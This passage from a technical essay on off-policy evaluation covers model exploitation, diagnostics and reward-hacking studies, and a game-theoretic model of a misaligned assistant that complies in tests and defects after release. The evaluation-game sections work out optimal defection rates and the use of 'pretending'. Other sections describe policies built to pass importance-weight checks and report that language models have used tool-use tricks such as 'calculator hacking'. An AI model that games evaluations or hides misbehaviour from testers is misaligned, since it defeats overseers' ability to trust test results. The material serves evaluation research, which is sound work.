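To separate harmless reversals from serious ones, the paper calls a model ε-exploitable if both preferences in the reversed pair exceed ε. Rewards at each step are between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for the next state, over all states and actions. The effective horizon h = 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, for example 10 if γ = 0.9. Reversals larger than ε are then impossible as long as h is no greater than

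H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

For ε = 1 this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. If the model's probabilities are never off by more than 0.01, reversals of more than one point of reward are impossible up to an effective horizon of 11 steps. The same guarantee up to 101 steps requires an error of at most 0.0001. The permitted error is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the horizon.

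An example from the proof shows that no better general guarantee exists. Give a patient one point for every day in a stable condition. One treatment always keeps the patient stable, and the other causes a permanent decline with a probability of 1 per cent a day. The model has the two treatments the wrong way round:

| Effective horizon | True value of the safe treatment | True value of the risky treatment | Size of the reversal |
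|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 days | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 |

The model swaps the two treatments' values, so an optimizer that relies on it always chooses the risky one. Over the longer horizon, an error of 1 percentage point per day reduces the patient's reward to about half of what is achievable.

Most reversals are smaller than this worst case. The paper compares several pairs of dynamics in a task with three states and an effective horizon of 10, looking only at policies that choose one action with the same probability in every state. For one pair with δ = 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. Another pair had a smaller δ (0.64) but a larger reversal (4.35, against a limit of 8.52), so the size of the model's error is a poor guide to how exploitable the model is.

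The larger obstacle is that δ is a maximum over all states and actions, including those the log never covers, so an evaluator can't determine it from the average error on logged patients. If a model is off by 0.8 for even one rare combination of state and treatment, the guarantee for ε = 1 holds only up to an effective horizon of 2.1 steps.

### Repairing a model with human preferences

Collecting new data where the model is wrong would reduce δ, but this may be dangerous or expensive. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose asking people which of two simulated events looks more realistic, and training the dynamics model on their answers. The approach borrows from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's choices between two behaviours.

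Human feedback can reinforce a model's errors or catch them, depending on what people are asked. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that an agent can walk through a wall and reach the exit of a maze in three steps instead of seven. People asked which route is better at the task may choose the shorter one and so reinforce the error, but they would reject that route if asked which is more realistic.

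For a simulated sequence σ of states and actions, the method adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each transition:

ℓ(σ) = Σₜ log T̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

It then treats the probability that a person prefers σ⁰ to σ¹ as 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ¹) − ℓ(σ⁰))), and adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences more likely. For single transitions, if the model gives colliding with the wall a probability of 0.2 and passing through it a probability of 0.6, the predicted chance that a person finds the collision more realistic is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. When people choose the collision, training raises its probability relative to passing through the wall.

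Each comparison carries little information, so RENEW tries to collect comparisons where the model is most likely to be wrong. It trains three versions of the model and starts more simulations from states where their predictions differ. It measures these differences again after each round of training.

In the main test, the researchers trained models of mazes on 500 recorded transitions per version, then repaired them with 1,600 preference labels. The table shows the percentage of transitions the models predicted correctly, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over ten runs.

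| Maze size | Before repair | Starting states chosen uniformly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 ± 3.6 | 89.7 ± 3.5 | 96.5 ± 1.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 ± 2.1 | 93.2 ± 2.4 | 97.2 ± 1.4 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 ± 2.8 | 92.3 ± 1.7 | 94.4 ± 1.6 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 ± 2.0 | 93.2 ± 2.3 | 94.9 ± 1.3 |

Both methods improved the models, and RENEW had the higher average at every size, though the intervals overlap in the two largest mazes. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels with uniformly chosen starting states made the original model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. In two simple control problems with continuous states, however, uniform choice did better when each question compared two candidates.

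The preferences in these experiments came from a program that knew the true dynamics and made no mistakes, not from people. Each question concerned a single transition. Even with these ideal answers, a model learned from scratch needed around a million labels to become about as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement between versions of the model. They did not train a policy in the repaired model and compare its predicted and actual rewards, so it is unknown how much exploitation the method prevents. A model with 97 per cent accuracy may still contain one passage through a wall, and a policy that finds the passage can take an impossible route to the exit. RENEW is also unlikely to generate a query about an error that all versions of the model share. In the sepsis example, three models that each add up the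 benefits of the two drugs would make the same wrong prediction.

A model's errors about medical outcomes are harder for people to recognize than the obvious violations of physics the researchers aim the method at, such as objects passing through each other. A doctor who sees one simulated patient recover after receiving both drugs has no reason to call the result unrealistic, because one patient in ten does recover. The model gets the frequency of recovery wrong, and comparing individual cases reveals this only if the doctor already knows which outcome is more common.

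### A case where predictions stayed close

Optimizing against a learned model does not always produce a large gap between predicted and actual rewards. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested a method that plans a short sequence of actions inside a world model, takes only the first action, and then plans again from the resulting state. At each step, the method generates five candidate sequences from a learned policy, adjusts each to increase its predicted reward, and picks the best.

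Spieler and Behnke checked whether the policy exploited its learned model on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a motor has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. The version they tested plans 15 steps ahead and has no penalty for uncertain predictions. Over three training runs, with ten test episodes each, predicted returns were quite close to actual returns. They conclude that the policy "may not exploit the learned model", and suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning are the likely reasons.

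The explanation fits the way errors compound. If the model overlooks a 1 per cent risk at each step, the overlooked risk reaches 14 per cent over 15 steps and 63 per cent over 100. Replanning also replaces the model's predicted state with the real one after every action, so an error at one step doesn't carry over into the next plan.

However, other features of the test made exploitation less likely. The agent kept collecting data during training, which allowed the self-correction that Chen and colleagues describe. The optimization was mild, since it adjusted each of five candidates only once. The agent also earned an average of only 147 out of a possible 1,000 points on this task, so we can infer little from the result about predictions for a highly successful policy. Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that their models may be less accurate on other tasks.

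An off-policy evaluator can't copy the replanning, because it has no real patient to observe after each simulated treatment. It could shorten its rollouts, but if the reward is survival at the end of a long stay, it then needs a second model, called a value model, to predict survival from the state where the rollout stops. Planning methods also use value models, which have errors of their own. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, Spieler and Behnke applied a value model trained on a weak policy's experience to a much stronger policy. The model predicted nearly the same value for every episode and greatly underestimated the stronger policy, probably because its training data contained no comparable successes.

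## Can the evaluator's own diagnostics reveal exploitation?

An off-policy evaluator cannot observe a policy's true value, but it can examine the importance weights and compare several estimates. These checks work best against accidental problems. A policy that takes a check into account, or that was optimized to pass it, can often pass while its estimated value is still wrong.

| Check | What it detects | How a policy can pass it |
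|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size (ESS) | A few records carry most of the weight | Spread the weight over many records, or rely on actions missing from the log |
| Average weight | Part of the policy's behaviour is missing from the log, or the logging probabilities are wrong | Offset the missing weight with extra weight on other records |
| Average weight per context | The estimate neglects some types of patient | Favour lucky records within each type |
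| Share of actions at the exploration floor | The policy chooses actions that the logging policy takes only when exploring at random | Exploit only actions that the logging policy takes more often |
| Disagreement between estimators | An error affects some estimators more than others | Choose actions for which the estimators err in the same direction |

### Effective sample size and average weight

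For the five sepsis records, the ESS is 3. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes two similar measures. Perplexity, which uses the entropy of the weights, is 3.7 here, and the inverse of the largest record's share of the weight is 2. All three fall when a few records have most of the weight, but none depends on which patients those records describe.

A low ESS is a sign of trouble, but *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) warns that a high one doesn't show that the estimate is good. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) gives an extreme case, in which n copies of a single record with equal weights have an ESS of n.

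The ESS can be almost perfect when most of the target is missing. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) shows this for neural samplers, which are networks trained to draw random points from a given distribution. The sampler corresponds to the logging policy, and the distribution to the target policy. One sampler drew points from only one of a distribution's eight clusters. Its ESS was about 99 per cent of the sample size, although 87 per cent of the distribution was missing. The weights were nearly equal because the sampler matched the distribution closely wherever it drew points. The ESS was perfect for the same reason in the earlier example of a dangerous dose that was missing from the log.

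The average weight would have revealed this problem, since its expected value falls by the missing share, here to 0.13. Xu proves that this check fails when the sampler reaches every cluster but in the wrong proportions, because the expected average weight is then exactly 1, even though the ESS falls. An evaluator therefore needs both checks, although the literature often treats them as alternatives. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) uses the average weight to find wrongly recorded logging probabilities, whereas *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* recommends the ESS instead, to guard against propensity overfitting.

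Evaluators can also raise the ESS themselves by smoothing the weights. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried this in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, using five language-model policies and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Smoothing raised the ESS from below 1 per cent to above 80 per cent, but importance sampling (IS) still ranked only 47 per cent of policy pairs correctly, about as well as guessing. A method that generated new responses and scored them with a calibrated judge model ranked 94 per cent correctly.

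They attribute the failure to poor coverage. Only 19 to 49 per cent of the logged responses fell in the region that contains 90 per cent of a target policy's responses. In their formula for the smallest possible standard error, these shares account for a factor of only about 1.3 to 2.1, but the total reported penalty is 24- to 61-fold. Most of the penalty therefore seems to come from mismatches within that region, which smoothing hides but does not remove.

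### A policy that passes the weight checks

Suppose a log contains 500 mild and 500 severe patients, and clinicians chose between fluids and vasopressors by tossing a coin. In the log, 400 mild and 100 severe patients survived, a survival rate of 0.5. The two treatments work equally well, so no policy can change that rate. Suppose also that every patient's record is slightly different, so a flexible policy can choose a treatment for each patient separately.

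A policy chosen with knowledge of this log can repeat the logged treatment for every survivor and choose the other treatment for everyone who died. The 500 survivors then each have a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the 500 other patients each have a weight of 0. The estimated survival rate is 100 per cent, but the average weight is exactly 1 and the ESS is 500, as one would expect for a harmless policy that gives everyone fluids.

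The average weight per context exposes this policy. It is 1.6 for mild patients and 0.4 for severe ones, because the policy gives most of the severe records little or no weight and compensates with extra weight on mild ones. Liu and colleagues point out that the expected weight should be 1 in every context, but that maximizing an IS estimate does not enforce this.

If the policy must also pass the per-context check, it can repeat the logged treatment for 250 patients of each type. It picks 250 mild survivors, all 100 severe survivors and 150 severe patients who died. The table's second-to-last column uses a doubly robust estimator with a correct outcome model.

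| Policy | Average weight, mild | Average weight, severe | ESS | IS and SNIS | Doubly robust | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids for everyone (expected) | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repeats every survivor's treatment | 1.6 | 0.4 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| The same, balanced within each type | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The per-context check removes the gain from counting mild patients more often than severe ones, but not the gain from picking records with lucky outcomes among similar patients. Dividing the patients into finer groups doesn't solve this, because in any group where half of the patients survived, the policy can still repeat only the survivors' treatments and reach an estimate of 1.

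Small groups also cause false alarms. In a group of ten patients, the policy that gives everyone fluids has an average weight of 0.4 or less, or 1.6 or more, about 11 per cent of the time. With one patient per group, requiring an average of exactly 1 would force the policy to copy the clinicians' probability for the logged treatment. The eligible-action rule avoids this by setting a lower limit on the weight among similar patients.

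Testing both manipulated policies on a new log would expose them, because their choices would no longer match who survived. If the logging probabilities are correct, a policy fixed in advance has an expected average weight of at most 1 in every context, so extra weight on some patients cannot systematically make up for missing weight on others.

But hospitals have to estimate those probabilities, and errors in the estimates can offset the drop in average weight that untried drugs cause. Suppose clinicians give a drug to 6 per cent of patients and the hospital estimates 5 per cent. If a policy always gives this drug to five patients in six, their expected average weight is 1.2. If it gives the sixth an untried drug, which has a weight of 0, the expected overall average is still 1, whatever the size of the log.

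As the example of the untried drug showed, a policy can raise its self-normalized (SNIS) estimate by shifting probability to actions missing from the log, which lowers the average importance weight. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes the same incentive for a recommender whose logs cover only a limited range of settings. An evaluator who looks only at the SNIS estimate would miss this shift, which the average weight would reveal.

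### Rare actions and disagreement between estimators

Some logging policies choose at random a small fraction of the time, which gives every action a minimum probability called the exploration floor. The evaluator can calculate what share of the target policy's actions have only this minimum probability under the logging policy. Unlike the ESS, this check uses the actions the target policy would take, so it can reveal a dangerous action that is missing from the log. A target policy can get around a cutoff set exactly at the floor by choosing actions that are slightly more likely under the logging policy. With a floor of 0.001, the check doesn't count an action with a logging probability of 0.002, but if the target policy always takes that action, each record of it has a weight of 500.

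Comparing the IS and SNIS estimates provides no diagnostic information beyond the average weight, because the SNIS estimate is the IS estimate divided by that average. When the average weight is 1, the two estimates are equal, as they are for both manipulated policies in the table.

A comparison with the direct method is more informative. In the same example, a correct outcome model predicts 50 per cent survival, far below the weighted estimates. But for unsupported treatments, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator agree even when the model is wrong. For the toxic combination of two drugs that clinicians never gave, both estimated 90 per cent survival while IS gave 0, and this 90-point gap is a clear warning. The gap shrinks to 10 points if the hospital codes survival as 0 and death as −1, because IS then implies 100 per cent survival.

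### The Wordle study

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, compares several of these diagnostics on policies that exploit a flawed reward. The experiment is small and has not been peer reviewed, and its off-policy results come from a single random seed. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. Green tiles mark letters in the right position, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word.

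The experiment used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and allowed only 156 words, so every importance weight could be calculated exactly. The logging policy was a version of the model trained to solve the game. It played 2,000 games and chose a random word 15 per cent of the time, so the exploration floor was 0.15 / 156, or about 0.001.

The flawed proxy reward was higher for yellow tiles than for green ones. The measure of real performance rewarded solving the game, with a higher score for solving it quickly. A policy counted as reward hacking if it had a higher proxy score and lower real performance than the model it was trained from.

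Seven attempts to produce such a policy by reinforcement learning failed. At first, exploiting the proxy earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more reward than playing well. The author then rewarded the total over a game, which favours long games, instead of the average per turn. Combined with the yellow-tile proxy, this raised the advantage to about 1.2. In the sixth attempt, the average length of the model's games rose to six turns, but it fell back below four by the end of training. The seventh attempt removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model and still did not produce an exploiting policy.

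The author finally made hackers by training the model to imitate a scripted player that pursued yellow tiles. One hacker solved 64.5 per cent of its games, up from 53 per cent for the starting model, but its real performance fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it delayed solving them.

All estimates in the table are of the proxy score. The per-turn estimators use only the ratios up to each turn, and the whole-game estimator uses the product of all ratios in a game. The ESS is a share of the 2,000 games.

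| Policy | True proxy score | IS, per turn | SNIS, per turn | SNIS, whole game | ESS | Share at floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | 0.385–0.401 | 0.395–0.413 | 0.484–0.513 | 0.397–0.413 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Sixth training attempt, not hacking | 0.382 | 0.398 | 0.482 | 0.396 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Degraded player | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.416 | 0.365 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Benign improver | 0.492 | 0.444 | 0.716 | 0.492 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
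| Hacker, lightly trained | 0.443 | 0.415 | 0.427 | 0.321 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Hacker that rarely solves games | 0.525 | 0.250 | 0.614 | 0.525 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.524 | 0.194 | 0.544 | 0.507 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Retracted hacker | 0.563 | 0.113 | 0.511 | 0.504 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The ESS measured how far a policy had moved from the logging policy, not whether it had become worse. The degraded player passed the author's threshold of 0.05, while the benign improver fell below it, although the improver played much better than the logging policy and its whole-game estimate was correct to three decimal places.

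The share of actions at the floor looks more promising. It was at most 0.05 for the three benign policies and at least 0.15 for the three hackers. But the retracted hacker weakens this pattern, because it did no measurable harm and its share was still 0.12, the same as the degraded player's. It had appeared to reduce real performance by 0.051, but two repetitions of its training gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002. The hackers' similar shares are also not independent evidence, because all of the hackers learned from the same kind of scripted player and exploited the same proxy.

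Disagreement between the estimators did not separate the hackers from the benign policies either. The three estimates differed by about 0.35 for two of the hackers and by 0.27 for the benign improver, but by about 0.1 for the third hacker and for benign drift.

The study's diagnostics do not include the average weight, but the published figures give an upper bound on it. The ESS is always at least the sum of the weights divided by the largest weight. For the hacker that solved more games, the ESS was below 10 games and the largest weight was 64, so the weights added up to less than 640 and averaged less than 0.32, which the check would have flagged. By the same calculation, the retracted hacker's average weight was below 0.08, so the check would also have flagged a policy that did no measurable harm.

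The author looked for a benign policy whose weights varied as much as a hacker's, to separate the effect of hacking from that of distance from the logging policy. The author found a match only for the hacker that solved more games. The author then divided the log into 20 parts and computed six diagnostics for that hacker and its benign match on each part: the ESS, the entropy of the weights, the share held by the top 1 per cent, the largest weight, the variance and the SNIS estimate. The first three separated the two policies perfectly.

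None of the six diagnostics passed the author's preset test for being specific to hacking. A diagnostic's correlation with the gap between proxy and real performance had to exceed its correlation with the variance of the weights by 0.15. The ESS came closest, with a correlation of magnitude 0.44 when it needed 0.50. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the author estimated the gap from the same unstable weights.

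These policies exploited the proxy reward, not the off-policy estimator. For all three hackers, the whole-game estimate did not exceed the true proxy score, so they gained nothing from errors in the author's main estimator. The author also did not build a hacker that used only words the logging policy often chose. Such a policy could have a high ESS and a low share at the floor.

### Evidence on language models that target an estimator

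A limited literature search found no experiment that tested whether a language model would change its behaviour to exploit an off-policy estimator. Researchers do apply these estimators to language models. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), for example, uses the direct method and the doubly robust estimator to compare models from logged data.

There is much more evidence that models exploit other kinds of evaluator. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists exploitation of learned reward models, visible test cases and the software environment in which a test runs. Some models used cached answers or manipulated a timer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found substantially more reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained further with reinforcement learning, than in DeepSeek-V3 itself. The survey gives their rates on a tool-use benchmark as 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero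 and 0.6 per cent for V3.

Training does not always find a flaw, as the Wordle attempts showed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained language models against judge models, including one with a known weakness as a positive control. One language model that had not been given examples of the exploit beforehand produced the relevant kind of answer only 5 times in 76,800 samples, and it never learned to exploit the weakness.

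A policy trained directly on an off-policy estimate can exploit it more easily. The estimate depends on the probabilities the policy assigns to actions already in the log, so training can raise the estimate by adjusting those probabilities, without the policy first having to try an exploit. Some of the overestimated policies in Liu and colleagues' tumour simulator were trained this way, though they were small networks with no information about the estimator.

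Landesberg and Narayan included a policy they call adversarial, but it was a model that gave unhelpful answers, not one designed to exploit the estimator. They caught it by generating new responses from each policy, having GPT-5 label a small sample, and comparing these labels with the calibrated judge's scores. The scores were accurate on average for three other policies but 0.31 too high for the unhelpful one, about 15 times the difference their coverage threshold was meant to make detectable. A hospital could run the same check only by treating some patients under the new policy.

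## What if the system behaves differently when it is evaluated?

To compute an importance weight, the evaluator needs the target policy's probability of the logged action. If the policy is a committee's written guideline, the hospital can look up the probabilities. If it is an AI system, the hospital usually has to show the system logged patients and record its recommendations. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Embedded Spaces* (2022) describes the general procedure for policies whose probabilities are unavailable, in which the analyst fits a model of each policy and then uses the fitted models in the estimate.

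### Two parts of the error

Write π_q for the policy that the system follows when the hospital queries it, and π_d for the policy it follows after deployment. If V̂ is the hospital's estimate, then

V̂ − V(π_d) = [V̂ − V(π_q)] + [V(π_q) − V(π_d)]

The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the behaviour gap. The statistical bounds in the earlier sections, including the uniform ones that hold for every policy at once, limit only the estimation error.

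In the first example, severe patients survive at a rate of 0.5 with vasopressors and 0.3 with fluids. Suppose the system recommends vasopressors for 75 per cent of these patients when it is queried, so V(π_q) is 0.45. After deployment it recommends them for only 25 per cent, so V(π_d) is 0.35. As the log grows, the estimate settles at 0.45, which is 0.10 too high.

More queries don't help either, because they reduce only the estimation error. With 100 answers for each type of patient, the hospital would know the figure of 75 per cent with a standard error of about 4 points, and it would have a 90 per cent chance of missing a recommendation that the system makes once in a thousand cases. Both problems are part of the estimation error, and further answers or direct access to the system's output probabilities would reduce them.

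For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the size of the behaviour gap cannot exceed

Σₓ p(x) · ½ Σₐ |π_q(a | x) − π_d(a | x)|

Among the severe patients, this limit is 0.5, five times the actual gap. To calculate the limit, the hospital would have to know how the system behaves after deployment, which is what the hospital wants to predict.

The two policies can differ even if the software tested is the same software that the hospital will deploy, because the system's input contains more than the context x in the log. It may include the date, the wording of the request or how fast requests arrive. If z stands for this extra input, the system follows a single rule, π(a | x, z), and π_q and π_d are that rule under different values of z.

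A behaviour gap can arise without any reasoning by the system. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* by Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) gives two examples. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to prevent fast reproduction by measuring it during test episodes, and the organisms evolved to reproduce fast in all other episodes.

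### The evaluation game

Kovařík and colleagues model testing as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may be misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers did not want. For example, a company tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks before releasing it for 10,000 uses. Each time, the assistant either complies by writing secure code or defects by writing code with a security flaw. The company cancels the release if it detects even one defection. Before testing, the company considers the assistant equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always complies.

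An assistant that can tell tests from real use could comply in every test and defect in all 10,000 uses, so the company would learn nothing from the tests about how it will behave in real use. A simple safety argument excludes this possibility by assuming that a misaligned assistant defects at a fixed rate. If that rate were 1 per cent, the assistant's chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and a pass would be nearly conclusive evidence of safety.

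Now suppose that the company has made the tests indistinguishable from real use and that the assistant remembers nothing from one task to the next. A misaligned assistant can then choose only a single probability of defecting, p, which applies to tests and real uses alike. In the model, it receives a payoff of 1 for each defection after release, u for each compliant use, and nothing if the company cancels. Its expected payoff is

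(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × [p + (1 − p)u]

The first factor is the chance of passing and the rest is the payoff after release. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best choice:

p = 1 − 1,000 / [1,001 × (1 − u)]

If the assistant gains nothing from compliance (u = 0), this is 1/1,001. The table compares that choice with others:

| Probability of defecting | Chance of passing | Defections if released | Expected defections |
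|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 500 | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

The tests catch this assistant 63 per cent of the time, and if it passes, it causes about 10 defections instead of 10,000. But a pass is weak evidence of alignment, because it lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50 to 27 per cent. Under the simple safety argument, the probability would have fallen to almost zero.

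With ten times as many tests, the assistant would defect a tenth as often. Its chance of escaping detection would still be about 37 per cent, but if it did escape, it would defect only about once. In this version of the game, more tests limit the harm without making detection more likely.

A small payoff u from each compliant use lowers the best probability of defecting. With u = 1/2,000, it falls to about 1 in 2,000. Once u exceeds 1/1,001, the formula gives a negative number, so the best choice is never to defect. Full compliance earns 10,000u with certainty. Defecting with a tiny probability p adds about 10,000p(1 − u) to the payoff after release, but creates a chance of about 1,000p of losing the 10,000u. The gain exceeds the loss only if 1 − u is greater than 1,000u, or u is below 1/1,001. At that threshold, 10,000 compliant uses are worth about as much to the assistant as ten defections.

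An assistant with a higher compliance payoff passes every evaluation and does no harm, but it is still misaligned. It behaves well only while it cannot recognize real use. If it later learned to, it would defect whenever it was sure that the use was real.

### Why more tests may add nothing

Real tests are rarely perfect copies of deployment. Kovařík and colleagues therefore consider an assistant that occasionally sees conclusive evidence of where it is. Suppose that a share Q of real uses contain something that could not occur in a test, while the tests never give themselves away. The assistant defects whenever it has this evidence. Otherwise it defects with probability p. If it gains nothing from compliance, its average payoff per use is

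Q + (1 − Q)p = p + (1 − p)Q

This is the same expression as before with Q in place of u, so the same threshold applies. If deployment reveals itself in more than one use in 1,001, the assistant does best to comply whenever it is unsure, and it passes all 1,000 tests with certainty. The table shows its best strategy when Q is 1 per cent:

| Number of tests | Chance of detection | Defections in 10,000 uses if released |
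|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 909 |
| 50 | 39% | 196 |
| 99 | 0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 100 |

Between 10 and 99 tests, each added test makes the assistant more careful, which reduces the harm but also the chance of catching it. With more than 99 tests, the assistant already complies in all of them, so adding more changes nothing.

The result is different if the assistant can recognize tests but not deployment. Suppose it recognizes 99 per cent of the tests and never has proof of being in deployment. It complies in the 990 tests it recognizes, so only about ten of the 1,000 tests put it at risk of detection. Its best choice is to defect in a tenth of the cases where it has no evidence of being tested. It then escapes detection 37 per cent of the time and defects about 1,000 times after release. More tests, or more realistic ones, would help here.

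All these calculations assume that the company recognizes every defection. Kovařík and colleagues also allow the assistant to "pretend", or serve its own aims while appearing to comply. If pretending serves those aims better than complying, a misaligned assistant never complies, and the tests can't reveal this. Off-policy evaluation has the same problem when the evaluator overrates a treatment. For example, the hospital's outcome model rated the toxic combination of two drugs as a good recommendation even when the system made it openly.

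The hospital's evaluation is also less sensitive than the company's. The company cancels the release after one defection, but the hospital averages over all patients, so one harmful recommendation in 1,001 cases would barely change its estimate. The paper presents these models as simplified illustrations and warns against treating results about a model as results about reality.

### Recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it

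Whether real systems behave like the assistant in the game depends partly on their evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing an evaluation, saying so and acting on it; only the last creates a gap between how a system behaves when it is evaluated and when it isn't.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) summarises mixed evidence on how often recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour. When Abdelnabi and Salem manipulated language models' awareness of being tested, safety-related behaviour shifted, but the size and direction of the shift varied across models. Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about testing in the written reasoning of open models, and this had at most small effects on the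 answers.

Evaluators usually measure awareness by having a language model search the system's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The measured rates can be very low. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on 3,000 outputs from each of six open models, given prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. For every model, at least 93.9 per cent of the outputs showed no awareness, and at most 0.2 per cent showed explicit awareness or a decision to adapt to the test.

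A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, 4.6. When the institute asked after each interaction, version 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 per cent of the time and version 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent between the two versions, so an evaluator who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that awareness was declining.

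Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was being evaluated may overstate its awareness, because the question itself can lead it to consider the possibility. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat spontaneous mentions as a lower bound on awareness and answers to direct questions as probably closer to an upper bound. For Opus 4.6, the figure is 2.3 per cent from spontaneous mentions and 45.5 per cent from direct questions.

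Donnelly and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activations can narrow this range. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading activations, none of which was given information about what the sign meant. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear.

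The sign is an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0 per cent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3 per cent. The model therefore seems to have relied mainly on whether a prompt looked like an exam question. The methods could not reliably detect a trace of even these conspicuous cues, so evaluators currently have no dependable way to measure unspoken awareness.

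### Simulating a deployment from logged conversations

One way to reduce the behaviour gap is to remove the cues that distinguish a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by testing new models on real conversations. They take a logged conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. Another language model checks the response for misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

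For a new model X and logged conversations from model Y, the forecast for one type of misbehaviour is

r(X → Y) = average over conversations h from Y of Pr(X misbehaves in its response to h)

The actual rate is the same average over conversations with X. The method uses no importance weights because the new model writes its own responses, so a response the old model would never have given causes no support problem. But the result depends on the grader, much as the direct method depends on its outcome model.

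The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 types of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparisons, the actual rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these, and the usual tests did so in 7. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content. The tests found no failures of this type in any of the models, so they predicted no change.

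The simulation did not beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the production data, and they later corrected some of the baseline figures.

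The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Any remaining difference between its simulated and production behaviour must come from the simulated environment, for example because the tools work differently. The rest of the error comes from using conversations with GPT-5.2, in which a different model wrote the earlier turns and users responded to that model. This second source contributed less error, and with a perfect environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

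In off-policy evaluation terms, the simulation draws the final action from the target policy but keeps the preceding states that the logging policy produced. This works tolerably when two models lead users through similar conversations, as successive GPT-5 models apparently do. The researchers caution that their results don't show the method would work for a new model with very different abilities or tools.

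The simulated conversations looked much less like tests than traditional evaluations did. When asked to classify complete transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. On this measure and two others based on the model's reasoning, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

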